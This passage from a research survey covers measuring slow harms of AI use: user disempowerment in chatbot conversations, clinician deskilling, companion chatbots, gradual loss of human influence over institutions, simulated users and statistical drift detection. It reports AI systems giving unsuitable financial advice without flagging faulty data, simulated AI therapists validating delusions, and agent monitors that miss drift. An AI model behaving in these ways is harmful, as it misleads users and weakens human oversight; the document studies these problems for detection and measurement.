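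A change in who gives feedback could produce the same trend even if people use Claude the same way. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, including 30 with disempowerment potential and 600 that they rate to complain about plain mistakes. A better model then halves the mistakes, and 300 of the complaints disappear. Users now rate 700 conversations, still including 30 with disempowerment potential, so that share rises from 3% to 4.3%.

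The researchers checked whether the increase came from a shift towards riskier topics. Those topics became more common, but the rate also rose within them, so the shift cannot fully explain the increase. This check doesn't rule out a change in who gives feedback, because that can also change within a topic. Among people who discuss relationships, for example, those annoyed by errors might stop rating while those in distress continue. Signs of vulnerability increased in the ratings data, but the researchers could not tell whether users were in more trouble, more willing to talk about it, or more likely to leave a rating when in trouble.

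Rating a random sample of all conversations each month, with the same rater and scales, would avoid the bias that comes from relying on users who choose to leave feedback. The December 2025 sample could serve as a starting point. Anthropic would then need to group users by when they joined. If people who joined in the same month showed more disempowerment potential the longer they used Claude, that would suggest drift. The overall rate could rise just as fast without any individual user changing, if each new group started at a higher level and stayed there. Telling these cases apart would require linking each person's conversations over time, which would reduce users' privacy.

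For all three kinds of disempowerment potential, users gave a higher share of thumbs up to moderate and severe cases than to the average conversation. Approval was also above average where a user had actually adopted a false belief, but well below average where a user had acted or judged against their own values, since those transcripts often contained regret. People apparently marked Claude down for the harms they had noticed. However, the ratings covered whole conversations and nobody rated alternative replies, so people who come for reassurance may simply give higher ratings.

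Sharma and colleagues then tested whether training would reward these replies. They used a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which reply people would prefer, to score replies to 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies changed the share of disempowering answers little. The training signal was therefore less harmful than the thumbs data suggested, but it did little to discourage the behaviour.

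### Clinicians before and after AI

Following the same people for longer gets closer to measuring outcomes. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) did this in Poland in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They found that after AI was introduced, experienced endoscopists detected adenomas less often when working without it. According to the counts in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the endoscopists found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients in the later period. At the earlier rate, they would have found them in about 184, or 39 more (95% confidence interval about 10 to 68). After statistical adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

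The researchers added in The Hospitalist that detection fell at several centres and among most of the endoscopists, all of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers were surprised that it fell further at centres that had started with higher rates. Regression to the mean could explain that difference. A centre with an unusually high rate in any three months has probably had some luck, and its rate will tend to drop afterwards even if nobody's skill changes. This would not explain a lower average across all the centres unless most of them had been lucky at the same time.

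Pedersen and colleagues, whose separate Norwegian trial found no significant loss, point to a difference in timing. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The loss might therefore be temporary. Pedersen and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people's gaze travelled less far across the screen when AI was marking polyps. If doctors carry that habit into unaided procedures during the weeks when they also use AI, detection could fall and then recover once they stop using it. The state variable would then be a viewing habit, which is easier to restore than a lost skill.

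Neither study had a comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI. A before-and-after study puts a person's starting performance, $w(s_0, 0)$, in place of the performance they would have reached by now without AI, $w(s^*_t, 0)$. The change it measures has two parts:

$$w(s_t, 0) - w(s_0, 0) = \left[ w(s_t, 0) - w(s^*_t, 0) \right] + \left[ w(s^*_t, 0) - w(s_0, 0) \right]$$

The left-hand bracket is the AI's effect on the person, and the right-hand bracket is whatever would have changed anyway, including experience, season and the mix of patients. In Poland, a seasonal dip would make the right-hand bracket negative and exaggerate the loss of skill. For trainees, the right-hand bracket is probably positive because they are still learning, and that could hide a loss of skill.

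The seven less experienced Norwegian endoscopists illustrate the difficulty. They found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of procedures before they had AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after losing it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues could not distinguish the last rate from the first. But procedures in the last phase took place on average 17 months after those in the first. If these doctors would otherwise have improved over that time, an unchanged rate means they did worse than they would have without AI. The trial's statistical model showed no significant effect of time, which makes a large underlying improvement less likely. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, so the trial could easily have missed a modest change in either direction.

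For the six experienced endoscopists, the corresponding figures were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. The AI had not helped them, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked it; a few found the alert sound disturbing. People who pay little attention to a tool are unlikely to lose skill by using it. The Norwegian result for experienced doctors may therefore reflect how they used this tool more than what happens to doctors who rely on one.

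In a longer study from Japan, half of the endoscopy rooms had AI. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises the results for 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. Doctors who already had high detection rates kept improving at unaided procedures, and those with low rates showed no significant change. This is some evidence against a steep loss of skill. However, Pedersen and colleagues object that three years is long enough for ordinary learning to hide deskilling. A study could address this by measuring the change over the same months at hospitals that had not yet introduced AI and subtracting it. This works only if both groups of hospitals would have changed similarly without AI, which researchers can partly check by comparing their trends in the years before AI was introduced.

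### A year of interviews

Detection rates show whether performance changed but not how. Over the year, Ehsan and colleagues used 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which hospital staff thought aloud as they worked. These showed that the change in how staff worked depended on the case, which an average over all patients would hide. A senior doctor ignored the AI's plan for a patient with unusual anatomy and said that such cases reminded him why his intuition mattered, while some less experienced colleagues trusted the system even in complex cases.

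At least three of the seven dosimetrists in the study complained of lost speed, so the complaint was common within this small group. The researchers also changed what they were observing. When staff raised concerns during the year, the team added a display showing who had altered a plan and why, to help people judge when to rely on the AI. In later workshops, participants helped design safeguards against skill loss. The display may have reduced the decline, while months of discussing lost skill may have made people quicker to see it in themselves. Without a second hospital for comparison, the researchers could not tell which influence was stronger.

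A few staff found their own ways to stay in practice. One person made at least one plan a week without the AI. A physicist had colleagues guess the AI's output before running it, and the closest guess won a free coffee. If the hospital had timed the weekly plan and recorded the guesses, it would have had the ongoing measure of staff skill that it lacked.

### A year with companion chatbots

The randomised trials of companion chatbots lasted weeks. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to chatbot characters, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. They measured how large a part the chatbots played in users' daily lives and how much users confided in them and used them for companionship. They also measured well-being with a standard questionnaire.

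People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and more intensive use a year later was associated with slightly lower well-being. The estimated effect through this route is tiny, with initial use one standard deviation above average predicting later well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower, after adjusting for initial well-being. The estimates for the routes through companionship and confiding were about 0.02. Early use had no significant direct link to later well-being.

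Time spent with other people appeared to account for much of the association. Use that was one standard deviation more intensive at the second survey was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person. Each standard deviation less of that time was associated with about 0.15 lower well-being. The product of the two is roughly 0.025, close to the 0.02 that Zhang and colleagues report.

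They interpret this as chatbots displacing human company, but the study can't establish the order of events because the figures for later chatbot use, time with people and later well-being all come from the second survey. The same correlations would appear if people who lost friends during the year felt worse and turned to a chatbot as a result. A third survey in between could show whether chatbot use rose before time with friends fell. The study also had no group of non-users, so it cannot show whether the average user would have been better off without the app.

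About 63% of the original participants did not complete the second survey. If the people the chatbots harmed most were the least likely to reply, the study would understate the harm. If people who were lonely at first later found friends and lost interest in the survey, the study could overstate the harm.

Of the 439 users who replied to the second survey, 108 had stopped using Character.AI, and each standard deviation of initial intensity nearly doubled the odds of staying. A company that looked only at its current users would therefore see average intensity rise even if no individual's use had changed. Zhang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing the same 331 continuing users at both dates. Among them, the number who described their chatbots as companions of some kind rose from 173 to 217. Departures cannot have directly caused this rise, but those who left may have included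 people who were losing interest in companionship.

The panel's results are consistent with the trials that found no clear average effect on mental or social health. Kirk and colleagues could estimate emotional health only to within 0.05 standard deviations, so they would probably have missed an effect of 0.03. The panel is long enough to show a slow change, but its design leaves the cause uncertain.

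### Institutions that need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to economies, cultures and governments. People influence these deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions also serve people because they depend on them. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to want productive and cooperative citizens, and companies need workers and customers with money to spend. If AI takes over most of the work, those reasons weaken, even if nobody intends harm and every AI system does what its owner asks.

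In the terms used for individuals, the state variable is how much institutions depend on people. Each time a cheaper or better AI replaces a person, the change can look like an improvement. In the milder of their scenarios, the economy grows, crime falls, public services improve and people may become richer, but people's influence over all of this shrinks, and the usual measures of success would not show it.

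Kulveit and colleagues also argue that repairing one system can strain another. Suppose a state taxes AI profits and uses the money to support people who have lost their jobs. The payments solve the income problem, but citizens now depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to rentier states, which live on income from resources such as oil and tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

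The argument depends on how much institutions behave well because they need people's work. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a stable democracy, which suggests that laws and habits can last after some of that need has gone. But Norway still depends on its people's work for nearly everything else, so it is a weak test of what would happen if that dependence ended too. According to figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite, workers have received about 60% of US national income for over a century. Their theory is thus about a future change, and there is no past society without this dependence to compare with.

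Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest how the change could start with ordinary chatbot use. Before AI replaces people outright, teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone. If the people on those teams defer to the AI on questions of value, institutions could move away from human values even while a person still approves every decision. The data on Claude conversations don't test this, because they don't show what organisations did as a result.

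### Indicators of human influence

Kulveit and colleagues call for metrics that would detect a loss of human influence early. For the economy, they suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They also propose metrics for culture and politics, and ask researchers to look for feedback between the three, such as AI's role in lobbying, which turns economic power into political power.

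The website *Tracking AI Influence* is an attempt to build such a dashboard. It collects indicators of AI's influence over economic, cultural and social systems, and places them beside recent news about AI in government, business and society. Putting the indicators in one place could help people notice when several move together. However, the site is meant to track AI's influence, while Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose influence. AI can gain influence without people losing any. For example, a small business owner who uses AI to do the accounts has given AI a larger role, but may have more control over the business than before.

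The main objection to many of the measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose, including adoption figures, is that they count AI use that takes power away from people together with use that doesn't. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, gives programming as an example. If everyone used AI to write all of their code, they would not necessarily have lost power in any important sense, and many people would see the change as a good thing.

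| Measure | If it rises because people are losing influence | If it rises for another reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP | Income and spending decisions pass out of most people's hands | People own the AI systems widely and spend the proceeds |
| Share of popular content that AI creates | Fewer people shape the culture | More people carry out their own ideas with AI's help |
| Number and depth of relationships with AI | People withdraw from one another | Isolated people gain some company |
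| Complexity of legislation | Citizens can no longer follow the law | Legislators take on more technical subjects |

The post proposes several ways to tell these cases apart, such as interviewing people in the sectors where adoption is rising or asking them directly whether they feel less in control. Interviews worked reasonably well in the hospital, where staff noticed a change that did not show up in the performance figures. Asking people is less reliable when the harm is a false belief, as with the Claude users who had adopted one and still held it.

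Researchers could also use a formal definition of power, such as a person's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. The post gives an objection to relying on this alone: somebody holding a remote control for the universe with unlabeled buttons is not very powerful. One reader adds that software for editing sound waves directly can in principle produce any sound, but most people can express far more with a piano.

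Another test is whether people can predict what a system will do. An artist can plan a picture and then paint it, while someone prompting an image generator often chooses among results they did not foresee. The physicist's coffee bet was a small test of this kind. But someone who has absorbed the AI's habits may pass such a test perfectly and still have lost the ability to judge whether the AI's output is any good.

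The most direct proposal is to test the people who approve an AI's decisions by sending them cases they should reject. Suppose two government agencies each approve 98% of an AI system's recommendations. An auditor slips 50 flawed recommendations into each agency's workload, and the first catches 45 while the second catches 5. Their adoption and approval figures are the same, but only the first is exercising much judgement. Another reader of the post warns that such tests tend to overrepresent errors that are easy to invent. They can also miss institutional failures, such as when an official spots a problem but keeps quiet for fear of liability, or when the agency responds too slowly to a correctly reported problem.

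### A forecast built on borrowed rates

Some researchers have tried to predict when the loss of human influence would become irreversible. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, models a government that delegates more and more decisions to highly capable AI because public attention rewards quick responses to visible crises. Write $C_t$ for officials' capacity to question and change the AI's recommendations in year $t$, and $D_t$ for the share of decisions they delegate. The model is

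$$C_{t+1} = C_t\,(1 - \delta D_t - \alpha U_t)$$

where $U_t$ is 1 if the capacity goes unused that year and 0 if not. Sahoo sets the loss from delegation, $\delta$, at 8% a year and the loss from disuse, $\alpha$, at 9%. With full delegation and no use, officials keep 83% of their capacity each year, so half of it is gone in under four years. The simulation reaches a point of no return after 15 to 20 years.

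Nobody has measured either rate in a government that uses AI this way, so Sahoo takes them from other fields. The 8% is based on studies of manufacturers that outsourced work, a privatised prison service and Pentagon contracting. These organisations all handed tasks to somebody else, but a prison service that no longer runs prisons is only loosely comparable to a government whose officials review an AI's advice.

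The case for the 9% is weaker. One source Sahoo cites as showing that complex skills decline by 10–20% a month without practice is a 2009 paper by Lewandowsky and colleagues, *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. The monthly rates also don't match an annual loss of 9%. A skill that shrinks by 10% a month loses 72% in a year, and one that shrinks by 20% a month loses 93%. Sahoo acknowledges this gap and describes 9% as conservative. But the monthly figures can support 9% only if they apply to governments, and in that case most of the capacity would disappear within a year.

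Changing the rates moves the point of no return to as early as 8–12 years or as late as 40–50. Sahoo finds it reassuring that capacity passes that point in every scenario. But the equation has no term for training, hiring or practice, so capacity can never rise in it. Any positive rates will eventually push capacity below any threshold above zero. The scenarios therefore agree because of the equation's form, and their agreement is not evidence about governments.

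Sahoo also compares the model with US federal budgets, in which inflation-adjusted spending on prevention and long-term planning fell from \$150 billion in 2007 to \$92 billion in 2024. Sahoo describes this as a drop from about 86% to 52% of all federal spending, which cannot be right, because \$150 billion is 86% of only about \$174 billion and the federal government spends trillions. The percentages may refer to a narrower total. Even if the fall in dollars is accurate, governments made little use of modern AI for most of that period, so something else must have caused much of the fall.

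Sahoo's proposed warning signs are more useful than the date. One is how often officials challenge an AI's recommendations. Challenges could become rarer because officials have lost the ability to object or because the recommendations have improved. Planting cases with flawed recommendations would help to tell which. An agency that repeated this test every year, with new cases of similar difficulty, could estimate its own rate of decline instead of borrowing one from prisons or factories.

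## Simulated users and replayed interactions

In a simulation, a researcher can start from the same point with and without the AI and compare the results, whereas observational studies have to estimate what would have happened without it. The researcher also knows every simulated person's true ability or mood, and can simulate years in minutes. *Long-term Measurements* gives further reasons to use simulations, including cost, ethics and the chance to explore risks that have not yet appeared in real users. However, somebody has to decide how the simulated people change, just as the formal models needed an assumption about how fast skills fade.

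### A tutor that underestimates some students

Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning*, simulated an adaptive tutor, software that picks each question to suit its current estimate of the student's ability. Each of 10,000 simulated students answered 100 questions, which an AI grader marked. For one student in five, representing people who write in a second language or a dialect, the grader marked 5% of correct answers as wrong. Both groups started with an average ability of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the grading errors were the only systematic difference between them.

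Write $\theta$ for a student's true ability, $\hat\theta$ for the tutor's estimate of it and $\beta$ for the difficulty of a question. The chance of a correct answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.7(\theta - \beta)}}$$

The tutor sets $\beta = \hat\theta$, so it always predicts a 50% chance of success. After each answer, it updates the estimate:

$$\hat\theta_{t+1} = \hat\theta_t + 0.2\,(r_t - 0.5)$$

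Here $r_t$ is 1 if the grader marks the answer right and 0 if not, so each mark moves the estimate up or down by 0.1. Students learn most from questions that match their ability, and forget a little at every step:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\, e^{-(\theta_t - \beta_t)^2/0.0288} - 0.002\,\theta_t$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ averages 0.02, and both $\theta$ and $\hat\theta$ stay between 0 and 1.

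The tutor's estimate of a student's ability settles where the grader marks half of the answers right. For most students, that happens when the questions match their ability. For a student who loses credit for 5% of correct answers, it happens when $0.95P = 0.5$, which requires a true success rate of 52.6% and questions about 0.15 easier than the student's ability. At that difficulty, the student learns at about 46% of full speed. The estimate stays low because extra correct answers on the easier questions offset the wrongly marked ones. The tutor predicts that half of the answers will be marked right, and half are, so checking its predictions against the marks would reveal no error.

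Unlike that calculation, the simulation includes chance. After 100 questions, the students with accurate grading had an average ability of 0.922, and those with grading errors had 0.884. The second group had improved so much that its progress alone would look like a success. The loss of 0.038, or about 9% of the growth, appears only in comparison with the counterfactual path. Without the grading errors, the second group also reached 0.922.

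The tutor's final estimate for the affected students was 0.593, which is 0.29 below their true ability. Most of that error was unrelated to language, because the tutor also rated the other group at only 0.682. The grading errors explain about 0.05 of the shortfall. These averages imply that the grader would mark about 54% of answers right in the unaffected group and 52% in the affected group. The tutor predicts 50% for everybody, so its predictions are slightly more accurate for the affected students, even though it underestimates their ability more.

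The loss depends heavily on how the tutor estimates ability. Kamalov and colleagues also tried a neural network that they had trained on the answers of simulated students:

| Correct answers marked wrong | Ability gap with the simple rule | Ability gap with the neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.000 | −0.002 |
| 5% | 0.038 | −0.003 |
| 10% | 0.089 | −0.001 |
| 15% | 0.147 | 0.007 |
| 20% | 0.206 | 0.025 |
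| 30% | 0.306 | 0.086 |

With the neural network, affected students still got easier questions at every error rate, but they learned less only when errors were common. The gap with the simple rule also shrinks, from 0.038 to 0.008 if students can learn from badly matched questions at a quarter of the normal speed, and to 0.013 if answers reveal more about ability. In the main version, answers reveal little because even the most able student gets the easiest question right only 67% of the time.

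Other changes mattered less. Varying the starting abilities gave gaps between 0.022 and 0.042, and starting the tutor with an estimate up to 0.2 too high or too low gave gaps between 0.031 and 0.044. When the two groups actually differed in prior ability or speed of learning, grading errors added 0.034 to 0.039 to the gap that would have existed without them.

The 5% error rate comes from a small test. The researchers wrote 40 correct answers in standard English, rewrote them with typical second-language errors, and had three small open models grade both versions. One model rejected two of the second-language answers, and the other two models rejected none. A difference of two answers could easily be due to chance, although the first model was also less confident about the second-language version of nearly every answer.

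As a remedy, Kamalov and colleagues have the tutor set a slightly harder question when a student's estimate stays well below those of classmates for five steps. If the student passes, the estimate rises to that level. This cut the gap to 0.003 and also raised the figure for unaffected students from 0.922 to 0.975, so much of the benefit came from correcting the simple rule's tendency to underestimate students in general.

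### Replaying the same conversations

A replay keeps real people's words and changes only the AI or its data. In *AgentDrift*, Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) ran 23-step financial advice dialogues with ten users twice through each of seven language models. One run used accurate market data and news, while the other used faulty data that made risky shares look safe and safe shares look risky. The users' messages were the same in both runs, but each run kept its own memory. At every step, the model recommended a ranked list of three to five shares out of ten.

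Evaluators usually score such lists by ranking quality. The standard measure, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), divides each share's expert grade by $\log_2(k+1)$, where $k$ is the share's place in the list, then adds up the results and divides by the best possible total. The experts' grades here were the same for every user, so the score would not change if a model replaced a steady telecoms share with a volatile one with the same grade, even if the user had asked for low risk.

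Wu and colleagues therefore also counted the steps at which the list included a share too risky for the user's stated tolerance. With faulty data, this happened in 65% to 93% of steps, depending on the model, while the ranking score stayed about the same or improved. Gemma 3 12B's ranking score rose from 0.651 with accurate data to 0.707 with faulty data, but a version of the score that gave no credit for overly risky shares fell from 0.383 to 0.218. In 1,563 steps with faulty data, no model's output included explicit doubts about the data's reliability.

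The ranking score also failed to show that the models gave unsuitable advice in 46% to 78% of steps even with accurate data. This is partly because the test offered only ten shares to choose from and counted a whole list as a violation if it included one unsuitable share. Still, the result means that the faulty data worsened advice that was already poor.

A paired comparison also needs a measure of how much two identical runs differ. When the researchers repeated the clean runs, the models they accessed through online services often gave different lists. Those differences were about half as large as the ones between clean and faulty runs. The models they ran on their own machines with randomness turned off gave the same lists each time.

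In 69 of the 70 pairings of a user with a model, the first violation came at the first step with faulty data, so the advice did not get worse gradually, despite the paper's title. *Sell Me This Stock*, a later version of the paper, reports that faulty data in the current step alone was enough to produce 95% of the violations, so the models' accumulated memory played little part. A one-step test that measured suitability would have found the problem, which ranking scores would have missed even over a thousand steps.

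Replays can show how an AI system's behaviour diverges over a conversation, but they can't show how the user would change in response. A real investor who lost money on a supposedly safe share might complain, trust the adviser less or leave. In a replay, the user's next message is the same whatever the model recommended.

### Simulated patients

Researchers have a language model play the user so that the user can respond to the system being tested. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) created 15 simulated patients with alcohol problems and had six AI systems, including ChatGPT and Gemini, act as their therapists. They ran 369 sessions, about four for each pairing of patient and therapist. The patients varied in the severity of their drinking and their readiness to change, and the researchers based the main patient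 types on a survey of 1,484 people with alcohol dependence.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played every patient. After each message from the therapist, it updated ten ratings from 1 to 5, such as hopelessness, craving and confidence about staying sober, and then wrote a reply to match. Between sessions, a language model wrote a diary of the patient's week and decided whether anything bad had happened, such as a relapse or dropping out of treatment. The next session started from there. The simulation exposed serious failures, including therapists that agreed with a patient's delusions or failed to calm a suicidal crisis. Experts can judge those replies unsafe whether or not the patient is realistic.

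The later course of a simulated patient's life is harder to trust. Six psychology professionals and three graduate students reviewed 30 transcripts and rated the patients an average of 3.77 out of 5 for realism and 3.47 for whether they could pass for real patients. All the transcripts came from first sessions, so the reviewers never judged whether patients changed realistically over several weeks. In another check, the simulated patients filled in standard questionnaires, and their answers closely matched the traits the researchers had assigned. But the prompts included those traits, so this mainly tests whether the model can follow a description.

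### How simulated users differ from real ones

Direct comparisons with people suggest that simulated users predict average responses better than individual ones. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four chatbots and rank them. They then had GPT-4o repeat the experiment as each person, using that person's background and stated values. The simulated and human results had a correlation of 0.98, though a high correlation is less impressive with only four chatbots.

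The simulated users picked the same favourite as their human counterparts only 32% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. When GPT-4o read the person's actual conversations, it matched their favourite 40% of the time. By comparison, people's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. Trajectory drift may affect only some users, so a simulation that gets the average right could still miss the people who are harmed.

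The simulated users who held their own conversations also responded less than real people did to chatbots that acted like friends. Among real people, each extra point on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking raised the odds of ranking a chatbot first by 12%. For simulated users, the estimated effect was slightly below zero. Relationship-seeking chatbots increased people's attachment in the earlier British trial, so a simulation with users like these could underestimate the risk of attachment.

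*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 real participants on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, too alike and rarely frustrated, which made AI agents look more successful than they were with people. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback than the real participants. Over many sessions, such users might keep using a product that real people would have abandoned, which could make a slow harm look larger or smaller.

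### Changes that the design allows

A simulated person can drift only in ways that the designer or the language model allows. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes 20 simulated students who consult a chatbot over 50 days. With a chatbot designed to incite them, their average dependence on AI rose from 0.116 to 0.632, and 14 of them stopped attending school. The designer wrote the rules for how dependence and self-reliance change, so the simulation can show what those rules lead to when students interact, but it is not evidence that real students follow them.

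Steenstra and colleagues leave more to the language model, but they chose the ten harms that it could record between sessions. They mention dependence on therapy as a common harm of treatment by humans, but left it off the list. A patient who came to rely on the chatbot for every decision would not count as harmed unless one of the listed events also happened. When the model records a relapse, the result reflects how such stories tend to go in the text it was trained on.

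Adding detail to simulated users does not necessarily help. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), an evaluation of AI mental-health support over time, gave simulated users different levels of health literacy. This changed the assistant's style but did not significantly change the measured outcomes. *Long-term Measurements* notes that most simulators cover only a few sessions and leave out the ordinary changes in people's lives. A real user may move house or lose a job during a year of using a chatbot.

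### Testing detectors on planted drift

Simulation is more reliable for testing drift detectors. Researchers can plant a change of known size at a known time and see whether a detector finds it. They also need cases with no change, to count false alarms. Kamalov and colleagues included such a check when they set the grading errors to zero, and their measures of unfairness were all at or very close to zero.

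*TRACE* (2026) provides 1,918 records of household tasks with five types of planted drift, including changes in the surroundings and a person taking over from the AI, along with records without drift. Human raters checked the labels. The labels include the time of each intervention, so a tester can see whether a detector responds and whether it responds too late.

A perfect score on planted drift can be weak evidence that a monitor works. In *Recursive Governance* (2026), a monitor for AI agents cleared all ten sound agents in a simulated collection and flagged all seven that had drifted. With only seven cases, a monitor that missed a third of all drift would still have about a 6% chance of catching every one. The designers also created both groups of agents, and an earlier method of setting the thresholds wrongly flagged three of the sound ones.

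Detectors often do worse on a system other than the one they were tuned on. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) took detection rules developed using GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model had 18 dialogues with planted drift and 12 without. One rule detected the drift in 6 of the 18 dialogues with Llama and 1 of the 18 with Gemma. A second rule raised an alarm in 11 of the drifting dialogues with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but also in 6 and 3 of the stable ones, respectively. Another monitor could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although the first planted change came at turn 34. Tests with planted drift can expose such design faults before anyone relies on a detector.

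These tests can't show whether real drift resembles the planted kind. For example, a detector that looks for falling marks might catch every planted fall but miss the failure in Kamalov and colleagues' simulation, where the tutor keeps marks steady by making the questions easier. To find out whether this happens on real learning platforms, Kamalov and colleagues propose searching anonymised records for students whose writing shows signs of a second language, and checking whether those students move on to harder material more slowly than others.

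## Finding a slow trend in noisy data

Unlike a researcher who plants drift in a simulation, someone monitoring real records doesn't know whether drift is there. A slow decline can also be much smaller than the ordinary variation from one measurement to the next. Suppose a hospital tests its staff's unaided skill once per period. Skill falls by 0.05 each period, and each test result has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. After 20 periods, skill has dropped by one standard deviation of the noise. How soon the hospital could detect the decline depends on which results it compares.

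### Neighbouring periods and fitted lines

The simplest check is to compare each result with the one before. The expected difference is 0.05, but each result has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The signal is $0.05/1.41 = 0.035$ standard errors, and analysts commonly want two or three before they believe an effect. The signal is the same size in period 100 as in period 2 because each comparison uses only two results.

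Averaging all of these differences cancels out every result except the first and last, so the average would reach three standard errors only in period 86. *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection* (Cao, Xie and Gebraeel, 2015) shows the problem with simulated readings from an aircraft engine as it wears. The trend was clear in the original readings but almost invisible in the differences between them.

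A straight line fitted to all the results makes better use of them. The estimated slope is

$$\hat{b} = \frac{\sum (t-\bar{t})\,y_t}{\sum (t-\bar{t})^2}$$

where $y_t$ is the result in period $t$ and $\bar{t}$ is the average period number. If each result has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the variance of $\hat{b}$ is $\sigma^2 / \sum (t-\bar{t})^2$. For periods 1 to $T$ that sum equals $(T^3-T)/12$, so the standard error of the slope is

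$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{12}{T^3-T}}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, the standard error of the slope is 0.0167 after 35 periods and 0.0160 after 36. A slope of 0.05 is therefore 2.99 standard errors after 35 periods and 3.12 after 36, so the expected signal first exceeds three standard errors at 36 periods. By then, skill has fallen by $35 \times 0.05 = 1.75$ standard deviations. With quarterly tests, the hospital would have waited nine years, and noise would delay the result even longer almost half of the time.

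Because $T$ is cubed, a few more periods add a lot of precision. A decline half as steep takes 56 periods to detect, which is less than double the original 36. The hospital could also run four times as many tests per period. If the errors were independent, this would halve the noise and cut the wait from 36 periods to 23.

Knowing the starting level saves about as much. Cao and colleagues give a formula for the delay when the level before the change is already known, and for a single series with a threshold of three standard errors it comes to

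$$\left(\frac{27}{0.05^2}\right)^{1/3} \approx 22 \text{ periods}$$

Skill would have fallen by 1.1 standard deviations instead of 1.75. This is a good reason to measure unaided skill thoroughly before introducing an AI system, since nobody can measure that baseline afterward.

### Baselines that move

Many dashboards compare the latest figure with a recent average. If the hospital uses the mean of the previous four periods, the middle of that baseline is 2.5 periods back, so the expected gap is $2.5 \times 0.05 = 0.125$. The standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{1 + 1/4} = 1.118$, so the signal is 0.11 standard errors. It stays at that level however long the drift lasts, because the baseline falls as fast as the skill does. Using the previous 52 periods raises the signal to 1.3 standard errors, but it doesn't grow beyond that.

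| Comparison | Periods until the expected signal passes three standard errors | Fall in skill by then |
|---|---|---|
| Each period with the one before | Never | No limit |
| Each period with the previous four | Never | No limit |
| Latest period with the first | 86 | 4.25 |
| Latest four periods with the first four | 47 | 2.30 |
| Fitted line, starting level unknown | 36 | 1.75 |
| Fitted line, starting level known | 22 | 1.10 |

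People make the same mistake without software. *Evidence of the shifting baseline syndrome in ethnobotanical research* recounts how the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly noticed that each generation of his colleagues judged changes in fish stocks against what they had seen at the start of their careers. A stock could shrink for a century while every generation saw only a modest decline. Ecologists call this shifting baseline syndrome. Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 case studies and found that younger people tend to have lower baselines for wildlife, natural resources, pollution and climate. Some of that gap could come from older people remembering the past as better than it was, which we can determine only from old records.

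The syndrome can also occur within one person's life, according to *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*. A planner who compares this month with last month has a moving baseline, unlike the fixed one used by the dosimetrists who noticed that they were slower than a year earlier. Staff turnover makes the problem worse, because a manager who arrives two years after the AI has never seen how the team worked without it and may take the team's present unaided skill as normal.

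### Adding up small deviations

Factories have long had to notice when a machine is drifting out of adjustment. The traditional control chart raises an alarm when a single reading is too far from its target, but it ignores earlier readings, so it is poor at catching small lasting changes. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds the evidence up. For a measure that might be falling, the running total is

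$$G_t = \max\left(0,\; G_{t-1} + (\mu_0 - x_t) - k\right)$$

Here $x_t$ is the new reading, $\mu_0$ is the normal level and $k$ is a small allowance. The total starts at zero and never goes below it. Each reading below normal adds to the total, and the allowance reduces it slightly every time. An alarm sounds when the total passes a threshold $h$. Without the allowance and the floor at zero, the total would wander further and further from zero even if nothing had changed.

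Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, works through an example with $k = 0.25$ and $h = 5.597$. It looks for a rise, but the arithmetic is the same for a fall. The first reading is 1.34 above normal, so the total becomes $1.34 - 0.25 = 1.09$. The second is 0.45 above, which brings the total to 1.29. Two readings below normal then return it to zero. The true average shifts after the tenth reading, and the total passes the threshold at the thirteenth, whereas a traditional chart misses the shift. The quick detection was partly luck, because the shift was about 0.45 standard deviations but the readings after it happened to average 1.38. Bourazas's approximation gives a usual wait of about 22 readings.

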